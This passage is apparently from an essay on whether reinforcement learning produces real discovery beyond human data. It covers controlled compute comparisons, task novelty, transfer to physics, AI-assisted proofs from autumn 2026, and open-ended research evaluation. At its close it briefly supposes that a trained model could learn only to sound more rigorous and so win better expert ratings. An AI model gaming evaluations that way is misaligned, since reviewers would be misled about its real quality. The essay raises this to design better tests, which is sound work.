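The test should also control for the computing used in training. A developer could use the same amount of computing on each of three copies of the base model, training the first by reinforcement learning and fine-tuning the second on human solutions to the same tasks and the third on its own successful attempts. If the second copy does as well as the first, interaction added little that human data could not have supplied. If the third does as well as the first, the added complexity of reinforcement learning was unnecessary. In the artificial-language experiment, imitating successful attempts helped only at first, while reinforcement learning produced further gains.

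Yue and colleagues' test of fine-tuning did not fairly compare human data with experience. The solutions used for fine-tuning came from DeepSeek-R1, which had learned partly by reinforcement learning, so the static data already reflected that model's experience.

The test tasks should be new to the base model. If it has already read the solution to a bug, training may only help it recall that solution. Developers can use bugs reported after the base model's training data ended, or generate entirely new tasks. Zhang and colleagues removed copies of the 2022 and 2023 AIME problems from their training data, and Yang included some competition problems published after all the models had been released. Developers should also repeat the test, since the same base model scored from about 8.2% to 10.3% across Zhang and colleagues' runs.

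Another check is to test models on tasks that never earned a reward. The models Yang tested had trained on mathematics, and for nearly all of them physics made up at most about 1% of the training data. In all 16 cases where the starting model already had enough tokens, the trained model was more reliable at physics too. This shows that the gains transferred, though physics problems also have definite answers and use much of the same algebra.

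Transfer can also be very narrow. In a smaller experiment, Yang trained an 8-billion-parameter model repeatedly on 60 hard physics problems. Its success rate on those problems rose from 10% to 28%, but it did not improve on 293 other hard problems or on a separate test set. Hints about how to set up each problem changed what the model wrote during training but gave no clear advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning on new problems.

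### The proofs of autumn 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, as Live Science (2026) reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* In November, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof for the case with no outside force, which Terence Tao (2026) discussed in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...*

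The same month, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song solved a decades-old problem about finding the cheapest way to connect a network. Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that they credited the main ideas to an AI model.

No human record contained these results, which makes them much stronger evidence of discovery than a higher score on AIME problems, whose solutions people already know. They also fit Silver and Sutton's expectation that agents will make discoveries where a program can check the outcome.

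The results do not show that human data is unnecessary. OpenAI's models learned from human text, including a great deal of mathematics, before they learned from outcomes. *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that AI-assisted searches found elliptic curves of record rank, a measure of how rich a curve's rational solutions are. The searches used a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. Buckmaster also says OpenAI took up its Navier–Stokes method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge, but OpenAI denies having seen that work.

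They also do not isolate the contribution of reinforcement learning. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours add up to about 100 years of work, and only one proof has to pass the checker. This resembles pass@k with a very large k, where Yue and colleagues found that trained models lost their advantage. The effort may also have depended on good tools, or on agents building on one another's results. To separate these causes, OpenAI would have to repeat the effort using a version of the model without reinforcement learning, with the same number of agents, the same tools and the same amount of time. That version might fail because it cannot keep working on one problem for long, which would also be informative.

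### From checkable to open-ended work

A proof checker lets an agent fail thousands of times and still deliver a correct result. Business plans have no such checker, so a client who receives 256 of them cannot quickly find the good one. In open-ended work, the quality of a single attempt therefore matters most. Reinforcement learning improves single attempts, but its most reliable rewards come from tasks that a program can check.

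Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on the two kinds of work. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but object that most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks with easily checked results. In their project CRUX, leading agents did open-ended research and wrote papers about it. Expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers.

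This is evidence against assuming that success in mathematics carries over to research in general. Some of it may carry over, because an agent's papers can improve and still fall short of publication. The agents also predate the autumn's models, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test regularly.

A more direct test of transfer would compare the same model before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Both versions would write research proposals, and experts would rate them without knowing which version wrote each one. The experts should also carry out some of the proposed research, since a version that has only learned to sound more rigorous could still get higher ratings.
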